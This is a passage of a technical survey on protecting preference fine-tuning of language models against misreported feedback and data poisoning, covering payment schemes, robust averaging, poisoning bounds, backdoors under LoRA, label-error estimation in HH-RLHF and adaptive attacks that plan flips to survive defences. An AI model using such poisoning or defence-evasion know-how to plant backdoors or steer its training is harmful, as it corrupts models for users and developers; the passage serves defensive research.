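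Payments can work without such an observation. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that when a developer maximises total welfare and charges nothing, groups can usually gain by misreporting their reward models. The classic remedy is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant for the loss his report causes the others. In the example with two providers, provider 1 gained 0.25 by lying, and provider 2 lost 0.5. If provider 1 has to pay that 0.5, he is better off telling the truth and paying nothing.

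*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another family of methods, peer prediction, which uses payments to draw out honest opinions when nobody can observe the right answer. The simplest versions pay people whose answers agree, but someone who knows his taste is rare may earn more by guessing what others will say than by answering honestly.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that most work on these payment schemes assumes the feedback comes from contracted professionals, and a developer could hardly charge millions of users for their ratings. Payments also deter only people who value the money more than the influence. A company that wants its product promoted may consider the fee an inexpensive form of advertising.

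### Adding near-duplicate answers

A provider who can add answers to the data may not need to lie to change the ranking. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 65% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. A's win rates add up to 125 and B's to 120, so a standard reward model ranks A first. If someone then adds a copy of C with one adjective changed, the totals become 190 for A and 200 for B. B now ranks first, even though every label is honest and C loses to both A and B.

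Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is vulnerable to this problem and propose a correction. They weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies then split the weight that either would have had alone. In the example, A would stay ahead if A, B and C started with equal weights.

They tested this on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies, the topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art. The weighted version gave roughly the same rewards with and without the copies. They present this as an illustration and don't claim to show how common the problem is in practice.

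The correction depends on how the developer measures similarity. A manipulator could look for paraphrases that people consider similar but that score as very different on the measure. Because the correction weights answers rather than people, it also doesn't address false labels or a provider who submits too many ratings.

### The cost to honest minorities

The strongest objection to all these rules is that they treat a strong preference the same as an exaggerated one. Suppose nine providers would each lose 1 unit of welfare if the model gave answer A instead of B, and a tenth provider would gain 20, perhaps because A includes a warning about an allergy he has. A gives the higher total welfare, but a majority vote or a median picks B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss in cases like this has no limit under rules that let a randomly chosen person decide.

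Removing suspicious feedback providers has a similar effect. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's judgement of what was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They see much of this inconsistency as noise that developers mistake for values. Even so, a filter that changes so many judgements also changes whose views count.

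One reply is that rewarding exaggeration does not help minorities much either. It favours whoever is most willing to lie and knows most about how the training works, who may not be the person with the allergy. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, the strategic provider sacrificed the welfare of ten honest people for a negligible gain.

Another is to choose a strategyproof rule that gives each group of providers influence in proportion to its size. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce, on average, the effect of answering each question as a randomly chosen provider would. The tenth provider would then get the warning 10% of the time instead of never. In their tests on four sets of human choices, including one in which 2,387 people compared language-model answers, this rule lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. Some of the 2,387 still ended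 up worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but the same was true of ordinary training and of maximising total welfare. Saboteurs who made up 1% of providers would also decide 1% of the answers.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also aims to represent groups in proportion to their size. Its method limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, and each group does best to name its true favourite answer, but the method is not fully strategyproof.

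Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose protecting people directly by maximising total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a set floor. In effect, the developer gives extra weight to people who would otherwise be harmed. This removed the worst outcomes in their tests, but it lowered average welfare, and by more as the floor rose. The developer also has to rely on people's reports to work out who would be harmed, and there is no proof that honesty is then the best policy. A provider who can claim to be harmed has a new reason to exaggerate.

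## Why protection weakens with many parameters and little data per person

Limits on each person's influence work best when honest providers largely agree and each supplies plenty of feedback. Language models are usually trained in the opposite conditions, with billions of parameters and many providers who each label a few dozen answers. Protection then weakens for three reasons. Honest people disagree, which makes a dishonest person harder to distinguish from them. Each person supplies too little data to show what they want, so the feedback of people who agree still looks different. And on a narrow topic, false comparisons can outnumber honest ones. More data from each person would show their preferences more clearly but would not reduce the disagreement.

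### Disagreement gives an attacker cover

Training repeatedly averages vectors, such as one gradient from each provider. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask how well any rule can estimate the average of the honest vectors without knowing which ones are honest. Suppose f of N providers are dishonest and every vector has a length of at most Δ. They show that no rule can guarantee a squared error below about

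(f / (N − f))² · Δ²

The proof uses a single set of data with two possible explanations. Suppose 90 of 100 providers submit −1, the other ten submit +1, and the developer knows that ten of the 100 are dishonest. If the ten who submitted +1 are dishonest, the honest average is −1. If ten of those who submitted −1 are dishonest instead, the honest providers are 80 people at −1 and ten at +1, with an average of −0.78. The developer sees the same 100 numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer. The two honest averages are 0.22 apart, so that answer must be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of the cases.

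If N − f vectors are at −Δ and f are at +Δ, the two possible honest averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. The error in the worse case is at least half that distance, and squaring it gives the bound.

Choosing a different rule only changes which case has the larger error. The median of the 100 numbers is −1, which is exactly right if the ten are dishonest and off by 0.22 if they are sincere. The mean is −0.8, which is off by 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Recruiting more providers does not help if the same share are dishonest, and neither does collecting more data from each provider, because the ten may really hold their view.

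This example has only one dimension, so the number of parameters affects the bound only through Δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to be large for language, where people sincerely complete phrases such as "the greatest of all time tennis player is" in different ways. They also cite earlier proofs that training can be made secure if most providers are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. Farhadkhani and colleagues use their equivalence between false gradients and false data to extend the impossibility result to people who submit only data, at least for convex losses with personal models.

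### What a squared error of a million means

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which one provider in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters. They say no rule can guarantee a squared error below 10⁶. They assume that Δ² equals the number of parameters, as if each of a vector's trillion coordinates were about 1. The bound is then (1/999)² × 10¹², or about 10⁶.

This is only a millionth of Δ², because the error has a length of 1,000 while the vectors can be a million long. In the example with −1 and +1, one dishonest provider in a thousand would leave the developer unsure whether the honest average was −1 or −0.998. If all thousand people had addressed the question, this uncertainty would rarely matter.

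The same error can matter more late in training. At the start, honest gradients may largely point the same way, so an error one-thousandth the length of each gradient changes little. As the model approaches the honest solution, those gradients cancel and their average shrinks towards zero, so even a small error can determine where training stops. The resulting shift is largest in directions where the loss has little curvature, as with a single flipped label.

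The figure of a million also depends on the scale of the vectors. If the developer clips each provider's gradient to a length of 1, Δ is at most 1 however many parameters the model has. The bound on the squared error is then about a millionth, but it applies to the average of the clipped honest gradients.

### Too little data from each person

Suppose every honest provider has exactly the same preferences, but each labels different prompts. The gradient from one comparison varies around the common average, with a standard deviation of σ in each of d directions. Averaging m comparisons reduces the variance in each direction to σ²/m. Over all the directions, the squared distance from the common average adds up to dσ²/m, so a provider's gradient typically misses it by

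σ√(d/m)

With σ at 1, 50 comparisons and 10,000 parameters, the distance is 14.1. Reducing it to 1 would take 10,000 comparisons from each person.

Saboteurs can submit vectors at this distance without standing out. If ten of 100 providers submit the same vector, 14.1 away from the common average, none of them is further out than a typical honest provider, but together they shift the plain average by 1.41. The average of the 90 honest providers has a sampling error of 1.49, so the attack is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 providers, a tenth of them dishonest, the honest sampling error falls to 0.15 because random differences average out, but the coordinated attack still shifts the average by 1.41.

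El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the lengths of gradients from language data follow a power law, so a few are extremely long. One unusual answer can therefore make an honest person who has supplied only a few comparisons look like an outlier.

### When most comparisons on a topic are false

The third problem is coverage, which can arise even when honest people agree and each has labelled thousands of answers. If 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons are false, 1% of the data is corrupted. But if all 1,000 concern a topic with only 200 honest comparisons, 83% of the data on that topic is corrupted.

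Suppose honest providers prefer the better answer 90% of the time and the false comparisons always favour the worse one. Then only 180 of the 1,200 labels on the topic (15%) favour the better answer. A model with a single parameter for all topics would barely be affected, because 89% of the labels in the whole dataset favour the better answer. A model that can learn each topic separately would learn the 15% rate. A real language model falls somewhere in between, since it applies some of what it learns on one topic to others. Extra parameters can make the problem worse by letting the model treat a topic as a special case.

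No loss that relies on the majority can correct this, because honest people with the opposite preference could have produced the same 1,200 labels. A loss that recovered the better answer here would be wrong for those people.

The developer needs other information, such as who supplied each comparison. If the 1,000 false comparisons came from two accounts and the 200 honest ones from 40 people, giving each account equal weight would reduce the local corrupted share to 5%. If the attacker spread the false comparisons over 200 accounts, the share would be back at 83%.

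### Errors that do not grow with the number of parameters

When data is scarce, honest gradients scatter in unrelated directions, but attackers who want to move the average have to push in the same direction. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys methods that exploit this difference. The attacker is allowed to inspect all the data and replace a fraction ε of it with anything. If the honest data has variance at most σ² in every direction and there is enough of it, these methods can keep the error in the estimated average on the order of σ√ε, regardless of the number of dimensions.

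The simpler medians do not achieve this. The coordinate-wise median makes a small error in each coordinate, and together these errors can reach the order of ε√d. For example, when a tenth of the data is contaminated on one side, the median is off by 0.14 standard deviations. The same error in each of 10,000 coordinates gives a total error of 14 standard deviations. The geometric median can also have an error of order ε√d if all the false points lie in the same direction.

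Statisticians already knew of a better estimator, Tukey's generalisation of the median, but computing it exactly is impractical in high dimensions. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient methods whose error does not depend on the dimension.

One such method removes points that create excess variance. If a share ε of the points lie a distance D away in the same direction, they shift the average by εD and add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. In 10,000 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, honest points typically lie about 100 from their average. If a tenth of the data is false and lies at that distance in a single direction, it shifts the average by 10. No individual point looks unusual, but the variance in that direction rises from about 1 to about 900. The method finds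 the direction with the largest variance, removes the points furthest along it and repeats until no direction varies too much. The remaining false points can add only about σ² to the variance, which limits their shift of the average to about σ√ε.

This is consistent with the bound from El-Mhamdi and colleagues. In their two-cluster example, honest providers disagree along one line, so σ is large and σ√ε is about 2εΔ, the same order as their bound. But the error depends heavily on how the disagreement is distributed. If the trillion coordinates of the honest vectors vary independently with a variance of 1, each vector has a length of about a million, but σ is only 1. With one provider in a thousand dishonest, the error could then be about 0.03 instead of 1,000.

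Reaching that accuracy would take an impossible amount of data. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in every direction, *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) gives the best possible error as the order of

ε + √(d/N)

The second term is sampling error, which exists even without an attack. Reducing it to 0.03 with a trillion parameters would require about 10¹⁵ providers, or more than 100,000 for every person alive.

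### Fewer providers than parameters

When data are scarce, a more realistic goal is to do as well as the average of the honest data the developer has. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested whether robust methods can do this. The table shows their results for 500 dimensions with a tenth of the data corrupted. QUE (quantum entropy scoring) is a variant of the variance filter that checks many directions at once. The last row is the sampling error expected from the honest points alone.

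| Method | Error with 500 points | Error with 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Variance filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Variance filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| QUE, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| QUE, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Honest points alone (calculated) | 1.05 | 1.67 |

With their original thresholds, both filters did far worse than no defence. They treated any direction with variance above 1.69 as suspicious, but when there are as many dimensions as points, even clean data have a variance of about 4 in some direction by chance. The filters therefore kept deleting honest points until few were left. When Anderson and Phillips added a term to the thresholds based on √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of points, the error fell almost to the level obtained from the honest points alone.

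Filtering was harder on real data. Anderson and Phillips took 400 sentences in which "field" meant a piece of land and recorded how four language models represented the word. They then replaced some of the sentences with ones in which "field" meant a branch of study. QUE nearly matched the average of the clean data, but only with an extra rule that stopped it from deleting too much. The ordinary variance filter failed badly on all four models, even with the corrected threshold, because it assumes that clean data vary equally in every direction.

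In another test by Anderson and Phillips, the clean data came from three separate groups, and several filters became much less accurate as the corrupted share rose. They suggest that the filters may have deleted one of the clean groups entirely. Honest feedback from people with different tastes could produce groups like these.

### How poisoning can defeat robust averaging

An accurate average at each step does not guarantee a good final model. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, shows this for linear and logistic regression when the developer combines the gradients of individual data points with a geometric median or a clipped mean. Suppose there are H honest data points, P poisoned ones and D parameters. Hoang proves that, with high probability, the attacker can make any model he chooses a stopping point for training if

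D ≥ 169 H² / P²

In these regressions, the gradient of each data point lies along its feature vector, and Hoang assumes that this vector points in a random direction. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so honest gradients reinforce one another only weakly. If each is scaled to length 1, their average has an expected length of at most 12/√D, so under the geometric median, H of them pull with a total force of at most about 12H/√D. The attacker adds P points whose gradients are zero at his target, and these can hold the median at zero against a pull of up to P. With a small allowance for chance, the attack works if P is at least 13H/√D, which is the condition above.

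In linear regression, the attacker can draw ordinary-looking features and label them exactly as his target model would. Hoang calculates that with 100 honest points for every poisoned one, the condition is met at about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang considers larger linear models trained on web data highly insecure.

However, the theorem also requires H to be at least 6,272 D ln D. At 1.7 million parameters, that is about 150 billion honest data points. Hoang gives a version for smaller datasets that requires at least 728√(H ln D) poisoned points. With 100,000 honest comparisons, this comes to about 870,000, so the attacker would be supplying almost 90% of the data. Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, so a real attack may need far fewer, but we can conclude little from the theorem about preference datasets of ordinary size.

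The attacker also has to choose the features of the poisoned data, which a provider who only labels answers cannot do. Hoang estimates that label flips are √D times less harmful, because the gradient of a flipped comparison still points in a random direction. The theorem shows only that training would stop at the target if it got there. For logistic regression with the geometric median, for example, the attacker could add comparisons between identical answers. Their gradients are always zero, so enough of them would stop training wherever it was, without steering it towards the target.

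Hoang's experiments tested the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which the theorem does not cover. They used 5,000 honest data points and varied how many features the model could use, adding the most informative first. As the number of features grew, the error fell and then rose, until the model was worse than an untrained one. In linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned points did serious damage. The best number of features fell as the amount of poison increased. Tests on images of handwritten digits and clothing showed the same pattern with at most 1% poison. In all these experiments the attacker sent false gradients directly, which allows more freedom than submitting comparisons.

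Grouping the data by provider should help, because a gradient averaged over many comparisons carries more information. Hoang conjectures, without proof, that the number of parameters needed for the attack then grows in proportion to the number of comparisons per provider, where H and P are now numbers of people. If everyone supplied 50 comparisons, a model could have about 50 times as many parameters before becoming vulnerable. Hoang also suggests, again without proof, that a similar threshold applies to neural networks, but expects it to be higher because their gradients do not point in random directions.

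### Training fewer parameters

Fine-tuning need not change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. If the number of parameters were all that mattered, this reduction should make poisoning much harder.

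Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT-large, an older language model, using six binary classification tasks. LoRA resisted backdoors better on most tasks, by up to 30%. But it lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when labels were flipped at random, and the gap widened as more labels were flipped. Across ranks from 4 to 512, lower ranks did better against backdoors and worse against random flips.

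Their explanation for the backdoor result is consistent with the coverage problem. To learn a backdoor, a model has to change its behaviour on prompts with the trigger but not on others. A low-rank correction has fewer directions in which to separate the two kinds of prompt, so honest data on ordinary prompts interfere more with the backdoor. For random flips, they argue that a low-rank correction is too simple to handle noisy labels well.

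Liang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for high-rank LoRA or full fine-tuning, which may account for some of the differences between the methods. Their main tests also used ordinary classification, and preference data may behave differently. Even a low-rank correction to every layer of a large model has millions of parameters, often far more than the number of preference comparisons.

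### Counting only the directions that matter

Honest gradients may hardly differ in the entries for many of a model's parameters. The typical sampling error then depends less on the number of parameters than on the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the total variance across all directions. Anderson and Phillips note that the expected squared error of an average of n points is at most this trace divided by n. If the trace is small, an average can be accurate even with far more dimensions than data points.

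Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, and honest gradients have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions and one billionth in each of the others. The trace of the covariance matrix is then 107, so a provider with 50 comparisons has a typical sampling error of about 1.5. If the variance were 1 in every direction, the error would be about 11,800. One measure of effective dimension is the trace divided by the largest variance, which is also 107 here, so the sampling error is roughly that of a model with 107 parameters.

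A low effective dimension would largely solve the problem of too little data per person, but not the other two. Providers can still disagree strongly along the 100 directions that matter. The remaining directions vary little because few honest comparisons bear on them, and an attacker may choose them for that reason. A developer who knew the normal variance in each direction could notice a sudden push along one of them, but a small group with a sincere and unusual need might cause a similar push.

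### Staying close to the reference model

Another reply is that developers already penalise movement away from the reference model. Suppose a developer limits the averaged gradient to a length of C and adds the quadratic penalty with strength λ. Training settles where the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient from the data, so the model ends up no further than C/λ from the reference. Hoang similarly concludes that a penalty on large weights rules out distant targets but has little effect on nearby ones.

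Many harmful targets may fall within the limit on distance from the reference model. With C at 1 and λ at 0.001, that limit is 1,000, while the attacker's target in the earlier test of deliberate label flips was about 20 away. A penalty strong enough to exclude such a target would also reduce the effect of honest feedback.

The Kullback-Leibler penalty does little to prevent large changes on rare prompts, because developers average it over all the prompts used in training. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger and the model's answers there diverge from the reference model's by 20, the average rises by only 0.002. Honest comparisons are also scarcest on these rare prompts.

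The reference model may also already be poisoned. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes experiments in which an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data planted behaviours that survived later fine-tuning, including training on human feedback. Keeping a model close to such a reference would help preserve those behaviours.

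### Sharing information between providers

A developer can also use what other people say to fill gaps in one person's data. The personal models of Farhadkhani and colleagues work this way, since people with little data rely mostly on the common model, while those with a lot mostly follow their own. In a simple version, the estimate for a provider with m comparisons is

(m × own estimate + k × common estimate) / (m + k)

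where k sets the strength of the tie. If k is 200, someone with 50 comparisons gets 20% of their estimate from their own data. The random error from those data falls from 14.1 to 2.8 in the earlier example, which makes honest people who agree look much more alike.

However, this also shrinks sincere differences to a fifth of their size. Someone who submits 2,000 false comparisons would get 91% of their estimate from their own data, so the method gives more weight to data from prolific saboteurs than to data from honest people with little time. It works better with a cap on how much each provider can contribute. The common estimate also has to be robust, since any error in it affects everyone.

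Alternatively, the developer could assume that people's preferences differ in only a few ways. If ten numbers describe each provider, such as how much they value brevity or caution, then 50 comparisons give a typical error of 0.45σ instead of 14.1σ. But the developer has to learn those ten dimensions from feedback that may be corrupted, and the model could not represent preferences that fall outside them.

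### Are larger models easier to poison?

The evidence doesn't clearly show that larger models are always more vulnerable, as the theory might suggest. Most of the recent work concerns pretraining, where a model learns from large amounts of text before anyone collects comparisons. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked at every size, although the larger models had trained on up to 20 times as much clean data, so the share of poisoned data required was up to 20 times smaller for them.

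This suggests that extra clean text did little to dilute the poisoned examples, as one would expect if little of that text was relevant to the behaviour the attacker wanted. Extra comparisons on unrelated subjects may likewise give little protection. The result does not show that a larger model learns more from each poisoned example.

Other results suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* reports a 2024 finding that a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But model size had no consistent effect in Fu and colleagues' attacks on preference data.

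*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) trained models of four sizes on data containing gibberish or unexpected switches into French, and measured the damage at several points during training. The relationship between the amount of poison and the damage changed as training continued, so a comparison between a small and a large model can depend on when each is tested. To isolate the effect of size in preference training, an experiment would also have to use the same model family, preference comparisons and corrupted share on each topic.

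## Estimating the corrupted share and testing the defence

Most of the defences described so far require a figure for how much of the data is false. rDPO needs an error rate, Trim-K needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and a trimmed mean needs the number of providers to drop. A guess that is too high or too low can be harmful, as the tests of Trim-K with the wrong K showed. A developer can try to estimate the corrupted share from the data, or assume a limit and test what happens when it is wrong.

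### An estimate without clean data

Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the corrupted share, ε, from the trained model. Hölder-DPO largely ignores labels to which the model assigns low probability, so in theory it fits the model to the clean part of the data, which makes up 1 − ε of the total. They then multiply the model's probabilities by an adjustable number ξ and find the value that fits best. If the loss has ignored the false comparisons, that value is about 1 − ε. This method doesn't require a validation set of comparisons known to be correct.

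Let pᵢ be σ(zᵢ), the probability that the trained model gives to the recorded label of comparison i. The estimate is then

estimated ε = 1 − mean(p) · Σ pᵢ^γ / Σ pᵢ^(1+γ)

The ratio of sums comes from the theory, but it is never below 1, so on its own it could never give a positive estimate. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply it by the mean of p, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. The estimate is then exact when the model gives every true label a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0. To find the suspect comparisons, they sort the data by p and flag those with the lowest values, up to the estimated share.

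The estimate depends on how far training has gone. Suppose 30% of the labels are false, and the model has a margin of m on every true label and −m on every false one. With γ = 2, the formula gives 0% when m is 0, 16% when m is 1 and 29% when m is 4. For a given model, a larger γ also gives a larger estimate.

The method relies on what Fujisawa and colleagues call the tail-contamination assumption. Some setting of the parameters must reproduce the true preferences exactly, and near that setting the average of σ(z)^γ over the flipped comparisons must be close to zero. The assumption is reasonable for lopsided pairs but not for close ones.

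### How well it detects false labels

On the film review task, the estimates were accurate with up to about 20% of the labels flipped, but too low above that. The table gives the results with 40% flipped. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| γ | Estimated share | Flagged labels that were false | False labels that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 (default) | 24% | 93% | 55% |
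| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

At the default setting, nearly all the flagged labels were false, but the method missed almost half of the false ones. A developer who deleted the flagged comparisons would still have a dataset with about 24% false labels. A γ of 6 would have worked much better, but choosing it requires knowing the actual share of false labels.

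Detection was nearly perfect on dialogues, with two small models and up to 40% of the labels flipped. This task was easier because GPT-4 had written the preferred answers and a flip usually marked a clearly worse answer as preferred. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped the labels at random in all of these tests.

### A quarter of HH-RLHF

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as published and estimated that about 25% of its labels were wrong. When they removed the flagged comparisons, the GPT-4 win rate rose for every training method they tried. DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data, so the method may be more useful for filtering data than as a training loss.

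The 25% could reflect honest disagreement rather than error. Once a model is certain about every pair, the formula returns the share of labels that differ from the model's predictions. If honest providers split 75 to 25 on every pair, the estimate would be 25% even if no label were false. *RLTHF* (2025) also arrives at 25% for HH-RLHF, by training a reward model on all the labels and counting those that differ from the model's predictions. The two figures are not independent, because both compare labels with a model fitted to the same data.

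The flagged examples that Fujisawa and colleagues print make this concern more serious. In one, a user asks how to snort cocaine, and in another, where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. In each case, both answers comply, and the annotator preferred the slightly less informative one. They treat these labels as flipped because the other answer is more helpful, but an annotator trying to avoid harm would deliberately make the same choice. Deleting such labels could make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, and an average win rate might not reveal the change.

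Some flagged labels are plainly wrong. Cao and colleagues describe a prompt that asked for a single number from 1 to 14. The answer labelled as preferred began with the right number and then rambled through pages of unrelated problems, and RE-PO gave that label a 3.7% chance of being correct. A more systematic check requires people to reread the answers. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports such a check on HH-RLHF, using influence functions to pick the 100 comparisons most likely to reflect a bias towards sycophantic answers. Annotators, who included the paper's authors, relabelled these comparisons without seeing the original labels and judged 55 of the originals to be wrong. They also judged the labels of 33 out of 100 randomly chosen comparisons to be wrong, so the rate at which careful people disagree with the published labels is about the same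 as the estimated error rate.

### Attacks that the ranking misses

Ranking labels by probability fails when the model learns the false preference. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the HH-RLHF comparisons used for DPO. A Qwen model gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability in 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before training and 99.6% afterwards. A ranking based on that trained model would place the poisoned labels among the most reliable. Hölder-DPO might resist such labels for longer than plain DPO did.

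Other detectors have also performed poorly against carefully designed poisoned data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested several against an attack on the reward models for image generators. One detector flagged pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred image unusually low compared with the other. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, it caught 4.5% of the poisoned ones, no better than chance. The best detector, which looked for unusual image features, caught 23.8%. If 1% of 100,000 comparisons were poisoned, it would flag about 240 poisoned pairs along with 4,950 clean ones. Feature-based filters also performed poorly in *DPOison-VL* (2026), which poisoned preference data for models that read both images and text.

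### Asking more than one person

Repeated labelling gives a developer information that a single label cannot. Suppose all honest people would choose the same answer and each label has a chance ε of being flipped. Two labels for the same pair then agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε²

If 82% of pairs of labels agree, ε is 10%. But agreement would also be 82% if every label were honest and a tenth of people preferred the other answer. It would be the same if dishonest accounts supplied 90% of the labels on a topic and all lied in the same way, because the formula gives the same agreement rate when ε is 10% and when it is 90%.

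Agreement on real preference data is low. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per comparison. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If annotators had simply chosen between two answers and made random errors, these figures would correspond to error rates of roughly 24% and 19%. However, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, different interpretations or different values.

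The estimated corrupted share depends on who does the labelling. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared human judgements of 209 pairs of answers with judgements made mainly by GPT-4. Trained experts agreed with the model 64% of the time, and members of the public 44%. A developer who dropped every labeller with less than 50% agreement would mostly remove members of the public.

Taking the majority of three labels works well against a small group if the developer assigns comparisons at random. When 10% of accounts collude, they supply at least two of the three labels on only 2.8% of comparisons. But if providers choose their own topics and the group makes up 60% of those who label questions about medicines, it wins 65% of the votes there, so voting increases the corrupted share on that topic. Three labels per comparison also cost three times as much as one.

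### Auditing one provider at a time

An audit compares each provider's labels with known answers or with other people's labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose standards drift over time. Audits are good at catching carelessness. In the preference data that *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses, each person labelled about 180 comparisons. Someone who clicks at random would agree with the consensus 50% of the time, which is ten standard errors below the rate for honest people if they agree 80% of the time.

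A saboteur who lies on ten of the 180 comparisons would still agree with the consensus 77% of the time, about one standard error below normal. Checking each topic separately would expose him, because he would agree on only about two of those ten comparisons, when an honest person would agree on eight. This works only if the consensus on the topic is honest. If his other accounts supplied most of the labels, the honest providers would fail the check instead.

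A sincere provider with an unusual opinion about medicines would get the same score as the saboteur. Asking people the same question twice, with the answers reordered, can distinguish conviction from carelessness, but both the sincere provider and the saboteur would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues question the more basic assumption that each annotator has a stable preference for the task to measure. A developer who wants to know why someone disagrees may have to ask for reasons and have a person read them.

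### Setting up a test

Since none of these estimates is reliable against someone who plans around it, a developer should also test the defence on corruption of known size. The test needs a written limit on the attacker that states how many comparisons he can control, how many accounts they can come from, which prompts they can concern, and whether he can write answers or only label them. An attacker who controls 1% of comparisons through two accounts poses quite a different threat from one who controls the same share through 500.

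The developer then trains a baseline with ordinary DPO on data that nobody has deliberately corrupted, using the same settings as the later runs. Ghitu and Wicker compare attacked models with such a baseline on prompts with and without the trigger. Real feedback is never certain to be clean, so the developer may have to train the baseline on a subset that people have checked. Training it several times with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

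Running the defence on the same clean data measures how much performance it loses when no feedback is corrupted. The assumed corrupted share should stay at the value the developer plans to use in practice. If the developer sets it to zero for this run, Trim-K becomes ordinary DPO and appears to lose nothing. A useful control is to delete the same amount of data at random, as *Phantom Transfer* (2026) does in its tests of defences against poisoned training text. If random deletion works as well as the defence, the defence is not identifying corrupted data.

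### Attacking the defence

The corruption should include random flips, flips of the comparisons with the highest impact, and flips chosen to reach a particular target. Yang and colleagues used all three, and rDPO was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones. Every method should train on the same corrupted data. *PLC-DPO* (2026) ensures this by sharing the random seed between methods, but it adds only independent random flips, at rates up to 30%.

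The hardest test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. Yang and colleagues designed their targeted attack for undefended DPO, and Trim-K happened to delete many of its flips. An attacker who knew K could calculate the same ranking and flip only comparisons that would survive the trimming. The remaining data would then be 43% false instead of 25%. Each flip would have a smaller effect, so the damage might not grow in proportion, but the size of the increase would have to be tested.

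Other defences call for other adaptations, such as flipping close comparisons against a redescending loss, or opening more accounts against a limit per account.

Tests like this are still rare for preference data, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *The Alignment Illusion* observes that most methods for hardening reward learning assume noisy feedback, not feedback optimised to cause harm. Research on other attacks suggests that the difference is large. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted attacks to 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which manipulate a model after training, and fully or substantially broke all of them.

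The developer should repeat each attack with the assumed corrupted share too low, correct and too high. Settings chosen with hindsight make a defence look better than it is. For one of its cleaning methods, *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) tries deleting 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data and reports the best result, which shows how well the method can do when the developer happens to choose the best percentage. *Phantom Transfer* varies the defender's knowledge more openly. In one setting the defender knows only that poisoning is possible, and in another the defender knows the exact attack and its target.

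Finally, the developer has to measure the behaviour the attacker wants as well as average quality. *TPO* (2026) tests both random flips and flips chosen by margin, but reports only average accuracy for them. The test also needs enough prompts, because a behaviour that never appears in 300 answers could still have a true rate as high as 1%. It should also cover topics with, for example, 1,000, 100 and 10 honest comparisons while keeping the number of false ones fixed, because a defence that works with 1,000 honest comparisons may fail with 10.

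### An acceptance decision with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has 50,000 comparisons and wants to know whether a new robust loss would stop a drug maker from promoting its painkiller. Only 300 honest comparisons concern headaches, and they come from 150 people. A simulated attacker adds 500 false comparisons about headaches, which make up about 1% of all the comparisons but 62.5% of those about headaches.

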